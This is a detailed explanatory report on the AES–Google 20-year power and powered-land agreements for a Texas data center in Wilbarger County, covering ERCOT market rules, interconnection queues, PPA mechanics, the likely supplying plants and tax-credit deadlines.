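# The 20-year power agreements between AES and Google for a data center in Wilbarger County, Texas

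## What AES and Google announced in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, the power company AES and Google announced 20-year agreements for electricity from new power plants beside a data center that Google is building in Wilbarger County, Texas, on the Oklahoma border. AES will own and run the plants. It also supplied the land and the contracts that let the site connect to the Texas grid.

Each company issued its own press release. AES (2026) and Google (2026) gave the same outline with different emphasis: AES presented itself as a supplier of land and power at scale, while Google dwelt on clean energy, electricity bills and water. Kalia (2026), in *AES signs 20-year power supply deal with Google*, a Reuters story from the same day, reported that AES shares rose 1.2 percent before the market opened. (One widely copied article puts the announcement in June 2025. That date is wrong.)

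AES is a Fortune 500 company based in Arlington, Virginia. It builds and operates power plants and owns utilities that distribute electricity to homes and businesses. It traded on the New York Stock Exchange at the time of the deal, and private owners took it over in December 2026.

Google has been in Texas for more than 15 years. In February 2026 it had two data center campuses operating in Ellis County, south of Dallas, at Midlothian and Red Oak, and was building others in Armstrong and Haskell counties. Google's blog post *We’re expanding our Texas presence with a new data center* described the Wilbarger data center as under construction too. Planning had started well before the announcement. Greg Tyra, the county judge (in Texas, the elected head of a county's government), said local officials had worked with both companies "for the last couple of years".

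### The parts of the deal

News coverage mostly treated the announcement as a power contract, but AES agreed to provide four different things:

- A site with its grid connection. AES secured the land and the interconnection agreements, which are the contracts that let a plant or a large customer connect to the transmission grid. The industry calls such a site "powered land".
- Shared electrical equipment. AES will build the "necessary shared electricity infrastructure" for the plants and the data center. Neither company itemized it; at a site of this kind one would expect substations, transformers and short lines.
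- Electricity from new plants. The two companies signed 20-year power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy a plant's electricity on agreed price terms. AES owns and operates the plants throughout.
- Energy management. Under a separate long-term agreement AES will provide "retail, cost optimization and related services" to the campus. Retail service presumably means that AES sells the campus its grid power and handles the bill. Neither company defined cost optimization.

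Google calls the arrangement "power first", meaning that the data center will start up alongside its own new supply. Both companies also call it co-location, which means building a large electricity user next to, or close to, the plants that supply it, usually with shared grid equipment. Google explained the term as "built in close proximity to", which leaves open how many miles separate the plants from the data center and whether power passes between them directly or through the public grid.

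Google used the word "clean" freely, as did Kleber Costa, the chief commercial officer of AES's US renewables business, in a statement for Google's release. In its own release, AES mentioned only "power generation" when describing the deal, and "clean" appears in a quotation from Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy. Google also wrote that the site would have its own "clean power and generation capacity", which could include equipment that is not clean. The announcement does not establish whether AES plans a gas plant.

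### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company gave any of the following:

- the price of the electricity
- the capacity of the plants in megawatts
- the type of plant, whether wind, solar, batteries or something else
- the date on which the plants or the data center will start up
- the size of the data center, in megawatts, floor area or dollars

The companies also did not say how many power purchase agreements they signed, whether Google bought or is leasing the land, or how long the "long-term" energy management agreement will last.

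Without these numbers, a reader cannot check the main promise that the new plants will "meet" the data center's load. Documents other than the two releases supply some of the missing figures, which appear in the sections on how AES assembled the site, on how much of the data center's demand wind and solar can meet, and on bills, taxes, jobs and water. Neither company confirmed those figures on 24 February.

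### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and capacity factor

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of producing or using electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy from one megawatt over an hour. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid and wholesale power market for most of the state, says that 75 MW can power 18,750 homes during peak hours, or 250 homes per megawatt (ERCOT, 2026).

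Developers describe a plant by its full power in megawatts, but few plants run at full power all the time. The capacity factor is a plant's actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A 100 MW wind farm would produce 876,000 MWh in a year at full power, so if it actually produces 306,600 MWh, its capacity factor is 35 percent. A 100 MW wind farm is therefore a poor match for a 100 MW data center, even when comparing only annual totals and ignoring calm nights.

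Company announcements often blur the distinction between capacity and energy. AES said its contracts with data center companies totaled "nearly 12 GW of energy", but a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, is a unit of capacity. AES did not say how many megawatt-hours the plants would deliver each year. Of that total, 9 GW came from power purchase agreements (PPAs) signed directly with hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the largest cloud-computing operations.

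### Google's Texas program on the day of the deal

On 24 February, Google said it had contracted to add more than 7,800 MW of new "generation and capacity" to the Texas grid through PPAs with developers. It named ten of them, including AES. If all of that capacity ran at a capacity factor of 35 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, average output would be about 2,730 MW. The average would be lower if some of the total is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

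Three months earlier, the total was more than 6,200 MW, according to Google (2025). The increase of about 1,600 MW is not necessarily the size of the Wilbarger plants. Google did not break down either total by developer or say whether the larger one included the new PPAs, and several other suppliers could account for the growth.

Google's announcements give no separate price for the Wilbarger campus. On 14 November 2025, Google announced that it would invest $40 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027. Governor Greg Abbott said this was Google's largest investment in any state, according to The Texas Tribune. Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $40 Billion in New Data Centers in Texas* (2025) reported that the plan included three new data centers, one in Armstrong County in the Texas panhandle and two in Haskell County near Abilene. Wilbarger County was not on the November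 list. In February, Google repeated the $40 billion figure without raising it, and it has since listed Wilbarger on its Texas web page among the campuses the $40 billion covers. Adding a separate amount for Wilbarger to that total would therefore probably count it twice.

Google had already planned to put a Texas data center beside a new power plant before Wilbarger. One of the Haskell County sites is next to a plant that the developer, Intersect, describes as 640 MW of solar panels with 1.3 gigawatt-hours of battery storage. The two projects differ in ownership. Google completed its purchase of Intersect in March 2026, whereas in Wilbarger County AES keeps the plants and Google buys the power they produce.

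### How the Texas wholesale market sets a price

ERCOT operates the wholesale market under rules developed by the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT). The market is "energy-only", which means generators earn money for the electricity they deliver and not for having it available, although ERCOT buys some reserves separately (ERCOT, 2025).

Trading happens in two rounds. In the day-ahead market, buyers and sellers submit bids and offers for the next day, and ERCOT sets a price for each hour. No electricity moves at this stage, but both sides can protect themselves against the next day's price swings. On the day itself, ERCOT runs the real-time market, where every five minutes it takes the cheapest available offers until supply matches demand.

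ERCOT's *Real Time 101* (2026), a set of training slides, gives an example of how the price is set. Demand is 1,100 MW. One plant offers 200 MW at $20 per MWh, a second offers 350 MW at $35, and a third offers 800 MW at $45. ERCOT takes everything from the first two plants and 550 MW from the third. All three receive $45, the price of the last offer needed to meet demand, so the cheapest plant earns $25 per MWh more than it offered to accept. If demand were only 500 MW, ERCOT would need only the first two plants, and both would receive $35.

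That example has one price everywhere because no power line is full. When a line reaches its limit, ERCOT must run a more expensive plant on the far side, and the price there rises. Prices also rise across the system when spare reserves run low, which encourages plants to stay on and customers to cut back. A large data center that bought all its electricity this way would pay a price that changed every five minutes and depended partly on its location. Buyers and sellers may also make private contracts outside the central market, such as a PPA.

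### The wait for a grid connection

For a company trying to build data centers quickly, how soon it can get power matters more than the price. Reuters' *Google says US transmission system is biggest challenge for connecting data centers* (2026) reported that, six weeks before the Wilbarger announcement, a Google energy executive called connecting to the transmission system the biggest problem in powering the company's data centers from the grid. The executive said waits exceeded a decade in some parts of the country. Techzine's *Connecting data centers to the power grid poses a major obstacle* identified the speaker as Marsden Hanna, Google's global head of sustainability and climate policy. Hanna said one power company had quoted 12 years just to study a connection.

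In Texas, the problem is the number of applicants. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reported that requests to connect large loads (sites whose peak demand is 75 MW or more) rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. By 26 March 2026, a month after the deal, ERCOT (2026) was tracking about 410 GW, about 87 percent of it for data centers. ERCOT's systemwide record for demand was 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

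Developers will never build most of this. According to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, ERCOT had 445.8 GW in applications in April 2026, of which 321 GW had no studies submitted. Large loads already drawing power came to 5.9 GW. Some developers file the same project in more than one place, and others have little beyond an idea and a map.

Even so, the speculative requests slowed down the serious ones. ERCOT used to study each large project on its own to see which lines and transformers the new demand would overload. Each new project changed the flows on the grid, which could invalidate a finished study of a project further ahead. Engineers then had to redo the study, which added cost and delay. A developer with signed interconnection agreements has already completed much of this process, so AES could offer Google those agreements as well as electricity.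 For a buyer facing waits like the ones Hanna described, the interconnection agreements may well have been the most valuable part of the package.

ERCOT changed the method in June 2026, when the PUCT approved rules for studying eligible projects in batches. On 3 August Governor Abbott called for a halt to new data center connections pending an audit of data centers' use of energy, water and public funds. The same day, ERCOT (2026) suspended the first batch study and all approvals to energize (switch on the power supply to) data centers of 75 MW or more. The queue was about 474 GW by then, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Rains's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (2026) reported that the state's environmental regulators resumed reviewing data center permits in November, but those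 permits are separate from ERCOT's approval to energize. ERCOT set 10 December 2026 as the date for filing its audit findings, a week before the PUCT was due to meet.

The projects affected by the August pause included 17 large sites that had completed every ERCOT step except the final approval to energize. The sites had a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW over five years. ERCOT did not name them in its presentation to the PUCT.

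## How AES assembled a site with a grid connection

### What powered land is

AES first supplied Google with powered land, which is building land that a developer sells or leases together with signed interconnection agreements for a large customer at that site. Despite the name, the land may not have power when it is sold. The substation may not be built yet, and in Texas the buyer still needs ERCOT's final approval to energize, a step that ERCOT suspended in August 2026.

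A company planning a data center could buy other things instead:

| Purchase | Land | Grid connection | Building | Electricity at an agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare land | Yes | No, the buyer has to apply | No | No |
| Powered land | Yes | Agreements signed | No | Only with a separate contract |
| Leased shell | Use of it during the lease | Yes, through the landlord | Yes, without servers | Depends on the lease |
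| PPA alone | No | No | No | Yes |

A shell is the outer building of a data center. The landlord brings power to it, and the tenant installs the servers and usually the cooling and backup power. Leasing a shell is quick, but the landlord keeps the building and the grid connection. A power purchase agreement (PPA) can cover electricity from a plant hundreds of miles away, but it does not by itself connect the data center to the grid.

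On an earnings call on 5 November 2025, AES (2025) said it had signed a deal to supply powered land to "a large data center customer", which it did not name. When an analyst asked how this differed from a PPA, Andrés Gluski, AES's chief executive, replied that under a PPA AES sells energy over a number of years, while with powered land it provides the site for the data center. The analyst then asked whether AES would own the land and build the data center too, and Gluski agreed that this was the way to think of it.

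That last answer doesn't fit AES's *2025 Annual report*, in which the company says it transfers such projects once they are ready for construction. The written account seems more reliable, since Google is building the data center in Wilbarger County.

### What the developer does before the sale

AES sells these sites through what it calls a develop-transfer agreement. It handles the permits, engineering and procurement, then hands the project to the customer before construction begins. AES had used such agreements to sell power projects to utilities, and the November 2025 deal was its first for a data center site.

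A developer typically starts by securing land through options or leases with several landowners. These cost little at first and let the developer withdraw if the site proves unsuitable. Wind and solar plants usually stay on leased land, but a data center is worth far more than the land under it, so its owner will generally want to buy the land.

AES next studies the site. Its web page for Four Horizons, an AES wind farm in the area, lists the studies it carries out. AES does a "critical issues analysis" early on to look for anything that could stop the project. Biologists survey birds, nests, bats and habitat. Engineers test whether the soil will hold foundations and study how water drains across the site, and a "Phase 1" assessment checks past uses of the land for signs of contamination. Wind turbines also need a ruling from the Federal Aviation Administration that they won't endanger aircraft,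 and AES lists a military review. AES has not published a list for the data center parcel, which would probably need the soil, drainage and contamination studies but not the bat surveys.

Applications to connect to the grid proceed while the site is being assembled. On a campus like this, the power plants need permission to send power to the grid, and the data center needs permission to draw from it. Each application needs its own grid study before the applicant signs an agreement and puts up money toward the connection. The section on co-location covers the Texas rules for these applications.

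Finally, someone has to design the substation and order its equipment. Transmission lines run at much higher voltages than a data center can use, so transformers step the voltage down, and circuit breakers cut off any part that develops a fault. In recent years buyers have often waited two years or more for large transformers, so a developer that ordered early is also selling its place in the manufacturer's queue. AES says procurement is one of its tasks in these deals, but neither company has said what equipment AES had ordered for Wilbarger County.

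A buyer could do all of this itself, but it would have to pay for the work, wait several years and risk finding out late that the site is unsuitable. Gluski said on the November call that customers were "overwhelmingly focused on time to power", and that few ready-to-build projects were available. AES put its US development pipeline at 46 GW at the end of 2025, compared with 7.6 GW of projects that had long-term contracts but were not yet running. Developers never finish many of the projects in pipelines like this, and a buyer of powered land pays to avoid that risk.

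AES receives payment for the site and also gets a customer for the plants next door. Neither company disclosed what Google paid. AES reported that US development services added $91 million to the operating margin of its renewables business in 2025, the largest item in that year's increase. Some of that could have come from Google, since the timing fits, but AES did not tie the sum to any customer.

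### Was the unnamed customer Google?

The site AES described to analysts in November is almost certainly the one in Wilbarger County. AES said then that the site was next to two of its power projects, that the deal included a continuing PPA, and that it would give details once it could announce them jointly with the customer. In February it announced a deal with Google that matched that description, and it again used the term "powered land". AES has not publicly linked the two, but it had described the November agreement as its first of the kind, and no other candidate has appeared.

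If the match is right, the call also helps answer whether the plants might include gas, which the February press releases left open. An analyst asked whether the site was co-located with a gas plant or with renewables, and AES's chief executive answered that it was connected "with the grid, but also with renewables". That describes the plan in November 2025 and doesn't rule out a gas plant later.

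### The hydrogen plant that came first

AES had been working in Wilbarger County well before Google's name came up. In December 2022 it announced a plant there with Air Products, a US company that makes industrial gases. The plant would use electricity from wind and solar farms to split water and produce hydrogen, a process called electrolysis. Oklahoma Energy Today's *Former Texas coal plant to be converted to $4 billion hydrogen factory* reported the main terms:

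- a cost of about $4 billion, with operations starting in 2027
- about 1.4 GW of wind and solar
- more than 200 metric tons of hydrogen a day
- equal ownership by the two companies
- a 30-year contract under which Air Products would take and resell all the hydrogen

The site was at a retired coal plant west of Wichita Falls, presumably the Oklaunion power station, which closed in 2020. Old coal plants appeal to developers because the transmission lines that carried their output are usually still there.

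The hydrogen plant, like a data center, would have used a large amount of electricity. Making a kilogram of hydrogen by electrolysis takes roughly 50 to 55 kilowatt-hours, so producing 200 metric tons a day would take 10,000 to 11,000 MWh a day, or an average of about 420 to 460 MW. That is around half of the 850 MW load reported for the Google campus. For either project, the developer has to find a windy, sunny site where the grid can also serve one very large customer.

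The Office of the Texas Governor treated the project as settled in its press release, *Governor Abbott Celebrates Construction Of Nation’s Largest Green Hydrogen Facility In Texas*. Air Products had not yet made a final decision to invest and was waiting for the US Treasury's rules on a hydrogen tax credit. In April 2024, S&P Global (2024) still described the project as the flagship of AES's hydrogen plans.

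Air Products pulled out in November 2024. Argus' *Air Products quits $4.5bn Texas renewable H2 plant* (2024) reported that its chief executive, Seifi Ghasemi, blamed the lack of an anchor customer, meaning a buyer that commits in advance to a large share of the output. Air Products itself was to buy the plant's output for 30 years and would then have had to find its own customers. The company had since decided not to invest again on those terms until it had sold 75 percent of the output of projects already under way. Some of its investors had been pressing it to take less of this kind of risk. The estimated cost had also risen to $4.5 billion, though Ghasemi did not give that as a reason.

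Argus reported that Air Products sold its development rights to its "partners", while Renewables Now's *Air Products pulls out of green hydrogen JV project in Texas* referred to a single partner. AES is the only partner named in the original announcement or the later coverage. By the end of 2024, AES probably controlled the whole project and had no customer for it.

### Did the hydrogen site become the data center site?

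No company has confirmed a link between the Google data center and the earlier hydrogen project, but a fair amount of evidence supports inferring one. AES is the developer in both cases, and both sites are in Wilbarger County. The Google campus is south of Oklaunion, the community that gave the old coal plant its name. The two AES plants that appear to supply the campus total 1,490 MW, close to the 1.4 GW planned for hydrogen. AES also signed the powered land deal within about a year of Air Products' exit, which is very little time to find land, finish the studies and obtain interconnection agreements from scratch.

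Some details don't fit. According to S&P Global, the hydrogen plant and all of its wind and solar farms were to be in Wilbarger County, but the larger of the two AES plants is in Baylor County, immediately to the south. The county judge also said officials had worked with both companies for a couple of years, which would put the first talks around early 2024, when AES was still promoting the hydrogen plant. AES may already have been looking for a second customer or a fallback, or the judge may have been speaking loosely.

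AES probably reused much of the earlier project, most likely its land agreements and site studies, and rearranged the plants. It is harder to judge whether AES also kept the project's place in the grid process. An application for an electrolyzer does not automatically become one for a data center, and neither company has said when AES applied for the connection that Google now has.

### Four Horizons and Crescent Solar

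Neither press release names the plants. The two likely candidates are Four Horizons, a 945 MW wind farm in Baylor County, and Crescent Solar, a 545 MW solar plant in Wilbarger County.

Four Horizons is further along. AES listed it among the plants under construction at the end of 2025, with operations due to begin between the second half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. It was the largest wind project on that list, and AES owned 75 percent of it. The company said it had contracts for all the turbines its US wind projects needed for 2027. In December 2026 the project's web page still described it as under construction.

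Crescent was not on the list. In March 2026, AES described the plant on its project page, *Crescent Solar*, as "planned" and under development, and gave no start date for construction or operation.

The case for Crescent rests mainly on location, since it is a large AES project in the same county as the campus. Four Horizons fits the timing, because Google's first two buildings are due for completion in March 2028. It also has no obvious buyer among AES's other Texas contracts. In 2024 AES signed a separate 15-year PPA with Google for 727 MW of Texas wind and solar, due to start in 2026 and 2027, according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2024). That power probably comes from the only two other named Texas projects AES had under construction at the end of 2025, which total exactly 727 MW. They are Armadillo, a 200 MW solar plant due in 2026, and Buffalo Gap, an old wind farm that AES is refitting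 to 527 MW by 2027. AES did not publish customers for these plants, so the match could be a coincidence, though that is unlikely. If they do supply the 2024 deal, Four Horizons is the one large Texas project on the list still without an obvious buyer.

Cleanview's *Dundee West Wind*, an entry in a database of power projects, describes another possible match, a 146 MW AES wind farm planned for Wilbarger County and due in December 2027. Crescent and Dundee West are both in the county, so they would fit AES's phrase "adjacent to 2 of our power projects" at least as well as Crescent and Four Horizons. But Google promised that the new plants would "meet" its load, and Crescent and Dundee West would have a combined capacity of only 691 MW, less than the reported load of 850 MW. Crescent therefore looks fairly secure as a match and Four Horizons probable. Dundee West could also be a third project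 alongside them. This report calculates the energy from Four Horizons and Crescent in the section on how much of the data center's demand wind and solar can meet.

### The land and the buildings

AES sold the land to a Google affiliate in December 2025, according to Baxtel's *Google*, a page in a directory of data centers. The page lists the site as 808 acres on Farm-to-Market Road 2897, south of Oklaunion, with expansions through 2034. This is the only published report of the sale, and neither company has confirmed it. The reported sale is plausible because its date falls between the November earnings call and the February announcement, and AES's agreements of this type end in a transfer.

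The 808 acres can't include Crescent. Solar plants commonly take 5 to 10 acres per megawatt, so 545 MW would need about 2,700 to 5,500 acres. Google reportedly bought the data center parcel, with the plants on other land.

Filings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describe two buildings on the same road. The department registers large construction projects to check them for disabled access. Its registrations are not building permits, and the costs and dates in them are the applicant's estimates. Zabalist, a website that republishes the filings, has a page for each building, titled *Project Rise 1A in Vernon, TX* and *Rise 2A in Vernon, TX*.

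| | Project Rise 1A | Rise 2A |
|---|---|---|
| State filing number | TABS2026025053 | TABS2026025297 |
| Registered | 11 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Owner as entered | Planton Investments LLC | Platon Investments LLC |
| Floor area | 991,000 square feet | 991,000 square feet |
| Estimated cost | $500 million | $500 million |
| Scheduled construction | 31 March 2026 to 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2026 to 31 March 2028 |

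"Planton" looks like a typing error for "Platon". Neither filing lists Google as the owner, but large technology companies often build through companies with unfamiliar names. Data Center Map's *Google Project Rise Campus*, another directory entry, attributes both buildings to Google. The road, timing and scale support that attribution.

If the buildings are single-story, they will together cover about 46 acres, less than 6 percent of the reported site. That leaves plenty of room for substations and the later phases that Baxtel lists.

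The combined $1 billion is unlikely to be the full cost of the data center. A common rule of thumb for large data centers is around $10 million per megawatt, excluding servers. Even if these two buildings took only half of the reported 850 MW, $1 billion would be about $2.4 million per megawatt. The estimates probably cover the basic structures and leave out much of the electrical and cooling equipment.

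The construction dates are also uncertain. The owner registered both buildings more than three months after their scheduled start, and Zabalist labels them "under construction" in one place and "pre-construction" in another. Google described the data center as under construction in February, which is better evidence that work has begun, although this was five weeks before the start date in the filings. Crews may have been clearing and grading the site by then, before starting on the buildings.

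## What a 20-year power purchase agreement commits each side to

The PPAs commit Google to buying power from AES's plants for 20 years. The length is the only contract term the companies published, so the clauses below are the usual ones in US wind and solar contracts, and the Wilbarger contracts may differ.

### The main clauses

The 20-year term usually starts when the plant begins commercial operation, not when the two sides sign. If the AES plants begin commercial operation in early 2028, the contracts would run until early 2048.

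Most PPAs set a price in dollars per MWh, either flat for the whole term or rising by a fixed percentage each year. A price of $45 that rises 2 percent a year reaches about $66 in year 20. If inflation ran at 2 percent, a flat $45 would by then be worth about $31 in first-year dollars.

The volume clause determines which side bears the risk of bad weather. Under an as-produced contract, the buyer pays for whatever the plant generates, whenever it generates it. Under a baseload contract, the seller promises a set amount of power in every hour and must buy power on the market to cover any shortfall. TotalEnergies, the French energy company, sells power both ways, according to S&P Global's *TotalEnergies targets AI-driven growth with premium power deals for data centers* (2026). Sellers charge more for baseload power because they bear the risk of a shortfall. In the winter storm of February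 2021, some Texas wind farms that had promised fixed volumes froze, and their owners had to buy replacement power at up to $9,000 per MWh.

The contract also needs a delivery point, the place on the grid where the two sides measure the market price. It may be the plant's connection or a hub, where the price is an average of prices at many points in a region. Suppose the hub price is $20 but full power lines have pushed the price at the plant down to $12. If the contract uses the hub, the developer absorbs the $8 difference, and if it uses the plant's connection, the buyer does. Putting the plants near the data center narrows this gap but may not close it, because ERCOT pays each plant the price at its connection and charges most customers an average price for a zone.

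Owners of renewable plants also receive a certificate for each MWh the plants produce, which they can sell separately from the electricity. A company needs these certificates to claim that it runs on clean power. Google calls the Wilbarger supply clean, so it almost certainly gets the certificates, though neither company mentioned them.

A power purchase agreement also sets a deadline for the plant to start operating. A developer that misses it typically pays damages for each day of delay, and if the delay lasts long enough, often about a year, the buyer may end the agreement. Delay would be a problem for Google's "power first" plan, because a data center that opened before its plants would have to buy all its electricity elsewhere.

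If one side defaults later, it usually owes the other the value of the remaining contract. For example, a buyer might quit with ten years left on a contract for 1 million MWh a year at $45 per MWh, when the expected market price is $35. It would owe about $10 million for each remaining year, or $100 million before any discount for early payment. Both sides normally back these obligations with a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee.

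### Physical, financial and retail contracts

Under a physical PPA, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity at the delivery point and then uses or resells it. Under a financial PPA, also called a virtual PPA, the plant's owner sells the output in the wholesale market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and the contract price in cash. The buyer never owns the electricity. Scout Clean Energy (2026) announced a financial PPA in October with the software company Oracle for most of the output of a 300 MW wind farm in Crockett County, Texas, that has been running since 2019.

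A retail supply contract, unlike a PPA, covers the electricity a customer uses hour by hour, whether or not any particular plant is running. A company with a financial PPA still needs a retail contract, and so does a company with a physical PPA unless it can trade in the wholesale market itself.

AES and Google did not say whether their power purchase agreements are physical or financial. Co-location and AES's role as retailer would make a physical contract natural, but a financial one could produce almost the same bill.

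### An example with invented prices

Suppose a plant delivers 500 MWh in one hour under a financial PPA at $45 per MWh. The plant sells its output in the market, and the buyer and the developer then settle the difference between the market price and the $45 contract price.

| Market price per MWh | Plant's market revenue | Settlement under the PPA | Plant ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10,000 | Buyer pays $12,500 | $22,500 |
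| −$5 | −$2,500 | Buyer pays $25,000 | $22,500 |
| $200 | $100,000 | Plant pays $77,500 | $22,500 |

The plant earns $22,500 in each case (500 MWh at $45). Compared with having no contract, the developer gains when the price is $20 or −$5, and the buyer gains when it is $200. A physical PPA gives the same result, because the buyer pays $22,500 for electricity worth $10,000, −$2,500 or $100,000 at those prices.

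For a data center that uses exactly 500 MWh in that hour and pays the same market price, the contract works as insurance against price changes. At $200 per MWh, the data center pays $100,000 for its electricity and receives $77,500 from the plant, so its net cost is $22,500. Its net cost is the same at $20 and −$5.

The protection weakens when output and consumption don't match. Suppose the wind drops and the plant produces only 100 MWh in the $200 hour, while the data center still uses 500 MWh. The market bill is $100,000, and the plant pays the buyer only $15,500. The data center's net cost is $84,500, or $169 per MWh, although it has a contract at $45. High prices and low wind often coincide in Texas because low wind helps push prices up.

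Another problem arises when prices turn negative, which happens when the grid has more power than it can use or move. Wind farms may keep running anyway, since many earn a federal tax credit of roughly $30 for each MWh they produce. In the −$5 hour, the buyer pays $50 per MWh to support surplus electricity. Buyers therefore often negotiate a floor, so that the settlement treats any price below zero as zero. In this example, a floor would cut the buyer's payment to $22,500 and leave the developer with $20,000.

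Finally, the buyer loses if prices stay low for years, because its fixed price will have paid for protection it didn't need. Texas prices stayed low in the summer of 2026, even though demand broke the 2023 record in both July and August. Wamsted and Feaster (2026), in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, called prices "low and stable" and credited the growth of solar and battery storage. One summer of low prices proves little about the next 20 years, and new data centers could push prices up again.

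### The energy management agreement

In most of the ERCOT region, the company that owns the wires is not allowed to sell electricity to the customers connected to them. Customers choose a retail electric provider, which buys wholesale power and bills them for it along with the wires company's regulated delivery charges. City utilities and rural cooperatives can stay out of this system, and most have. AES's promise to provide retail service suggests that the campus is in an area open to retail competition.

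The retail provider needs someone to trade power. Each day a trader forecasts how much the campus will use and the plants will produce in each hour of the next day, then buys or sells the expected difference in the day-ahead market. The forecasts are never quite right, so the remaining difference settles at the real-time price.

These trades can change the cost of power considerably. In this invented example, a campus uses a steady 400 MW and buys everything its plants produce at $45 per MWh. It sells its surplus at $15 per MWh in a windy hour, when other wind farms nearby are also producing, and buys its shortfall at $70 in a calm hour.

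| | Windy hour | Calm hour |
|---|---|---|
| Campus use | 400 MWh | 400 MWh |
| Plant output | 700 MWh | 150 MWh |
| Cost of PPA power | $31,500 | $6,750 |
| Market trade | Sells 300 MWh for $4,500 | Buys 250 MWh for $17,500 |
| Net cost | $27,000 | $24,250 |

Over the two hours the plants produce 850 MWh and the campus uses only 800 MWh, so on paper it has more than enough power. Yet it pays $51,250, which is about $64 per MWh and not $45. (How well the output of the actual plants would cover the campus's demand is a question for a later section.)

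"Cost optimization" presumably means reducing that extra cost. If a battery moved 200 MWh from the windy hour to the calm one, the campus would give up $3,000 in sales and avoid $14,000 in purchases, saving $11,000 before the cost of the battery and the energy lost in charging it. Google could also run less urgent computing when power is cheap, and AES could buy some power in advance. A manager might also recommend using less power at the times of peak demand that affect a customer's transmission charges.

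Google could probably do more of this work itself. S&P Global reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies were building their own trading teams. Handing the work to AES is simpler, but AES also owns the plants, so the two companies' interests won't always match. For example, when the power price is negative, Google may save money if a wind farm shuts down, while the wind farm's owner loses its tax credit. The contracts presumably have rules for such cases.

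### Why a long contract helps AES borrow

A wind or solar plant has no fuel to buy, so nearly all of its costs come before it sells any power. Developers borrow much of the money, and lenders want to know what the plant will earn. A PPA replaces an unknown market price with a known one. AES said in its annual report that long-term contracts limit the volatility of its results and cash flow, and it listed managing its customers' credit risk among its risks. Google is a very good credit risk, which should make loans easier to get.

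A longer contract supports a larger loan, as this rough example, again with invented figures, shows. The 100 MW wind farm from the first section produces 306,600 MWh a year, which earns $13.8 million at $45 per MWh. If running it costs $3.8 million a year, about $10 million is left. A cautious bank might want $1.30 of that cash for every dollar of loan payments, which allows payments of $7.7 million a year. If the bank also wants its money back two years before the contract ends, a 20-year PPA leaves 18 years of payments, enough to repay a loan of about $83 million at 6 percent interest. A 15-year PPA leaves 13 years, enough to repay only about $68 million.

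Twenty years is long for the current market. Rob Collier of LevelTen Energy, which runs a marketplace for PPAs, told S&P Global that the average contract for a new plant lasts 14 to 15 years. He said buyers were showing more interest in shorter contracts, but new projects still needed long ones to get financing. Contracts of three to five years suit older plants with much of their debt already paid off.

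Fifteen days before the AES announcement, Google signed shorter, 15-year contracts with TotalEnergies to supply its Texas data centers from two new solar farms (TotalEnergies, 2026).

| | AES contracts | TotalEnergies contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 24 February 2026 | 9 February 2026 |
| Term | 20 years | 15 years |
| Plants | Not disclosed | Wichita (805 MW) and Mustang Creek (195 MW), both solar |
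| Expected energy | Not disclosed | 28 million MWh over the term |
| Land and grid connection for a data center | Included in the deal | Optional, for up to 1.5 GW |
| Price | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The TotalEnergies figures work out at about 1.87 million MWh a year, an average of 213 MW from 1,000 MW of panels, or a capacity factor of about 21 percent. The company stated the capacity of the panels, which is normally higher than the power a solar farm can send to the grid. Measured against that power, the capacity factor would normally be higher.

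AES doesn't always need a 20-year contract, since its earlier PPA with Google was for 15 years. Google may have agreed to five more years in Wilbarger County because it can't move a data center if power becomes cheaper somewhere else, and it will probably need electricity there for decades. The longer term may also have lowered Google's price, because AES can spread the cost of the plants over more years. But it also adds five years in which newer plants could sell power for less than Google's contract price.

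### The federal tax-credit deadlines

Since the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the US budget law of 4 July 2025, the cost of wind and solar power has depended heavily on when a developer starts construction. The federal government offers two tax credits for clean power plants, and an owner can claim only one of them for a given plant. The production credit pays for each MWh over a plant's first ten years, so it would cover only the first half of a 20-year PPA. The investment credit pays back part of the construction cost.

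The law ends both credits for wind and solar plants that miss its dates. The IRS (2025), the federal tax agency, and the accounting firm EY (2025) set out the deadlines:

- Plants that began construction in 2025 have until the end of 2029 to enter service.
- Plants that began between 1 January and 4 July 2026 have until the end of 2030.
- Plants that began after 4 July 2026 have only until the end of 2027.

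A developer that started work on 5 July 2026 therefore had three years less than one that started the day before. Projects that began after 2025 must also meet limits on equipment from certain foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. A&O Shearman's *Highlights of the new sections 45Y and 48E wind and solar beginning-of-construction* calls these limits the "material assistance rules".

The test for beginning construction has been in dispute. Developers could once qualify by spending 5 percent of a project's cost, often by buying equipment and storing it. In August 2025 the IRS largely removed that option and required physical work. A court threw out the IRS guidance shortly before the July 2026 deadline, but Acharya (2026), in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*, expected little effect on projects. Most developers had presumably planned around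 the stricter test by then. The ruling concerned the test for starting construction, while the dates are set by law.

Four Horizons, the wind farm that probably supplies the campus, looks likely to meet its deadline. If construction began in 2025, starting up by mid-2028 as planned would leave AES about 18 months to spare.

Crescent Solar is less certain, since AES still described it as planned in March 2026. If AES began qualifying work there by 4 July, it has until the end of 2030 to finish the 545 MW solar plant. Otherwise it would have to finish by the end of 2027, which would be difficult. AES and Google announced the agreements just over four months before the July deadline, so AES had a strong reason to start work quickly. S&P Global reported that the deadline was speeding up deals across the industry.

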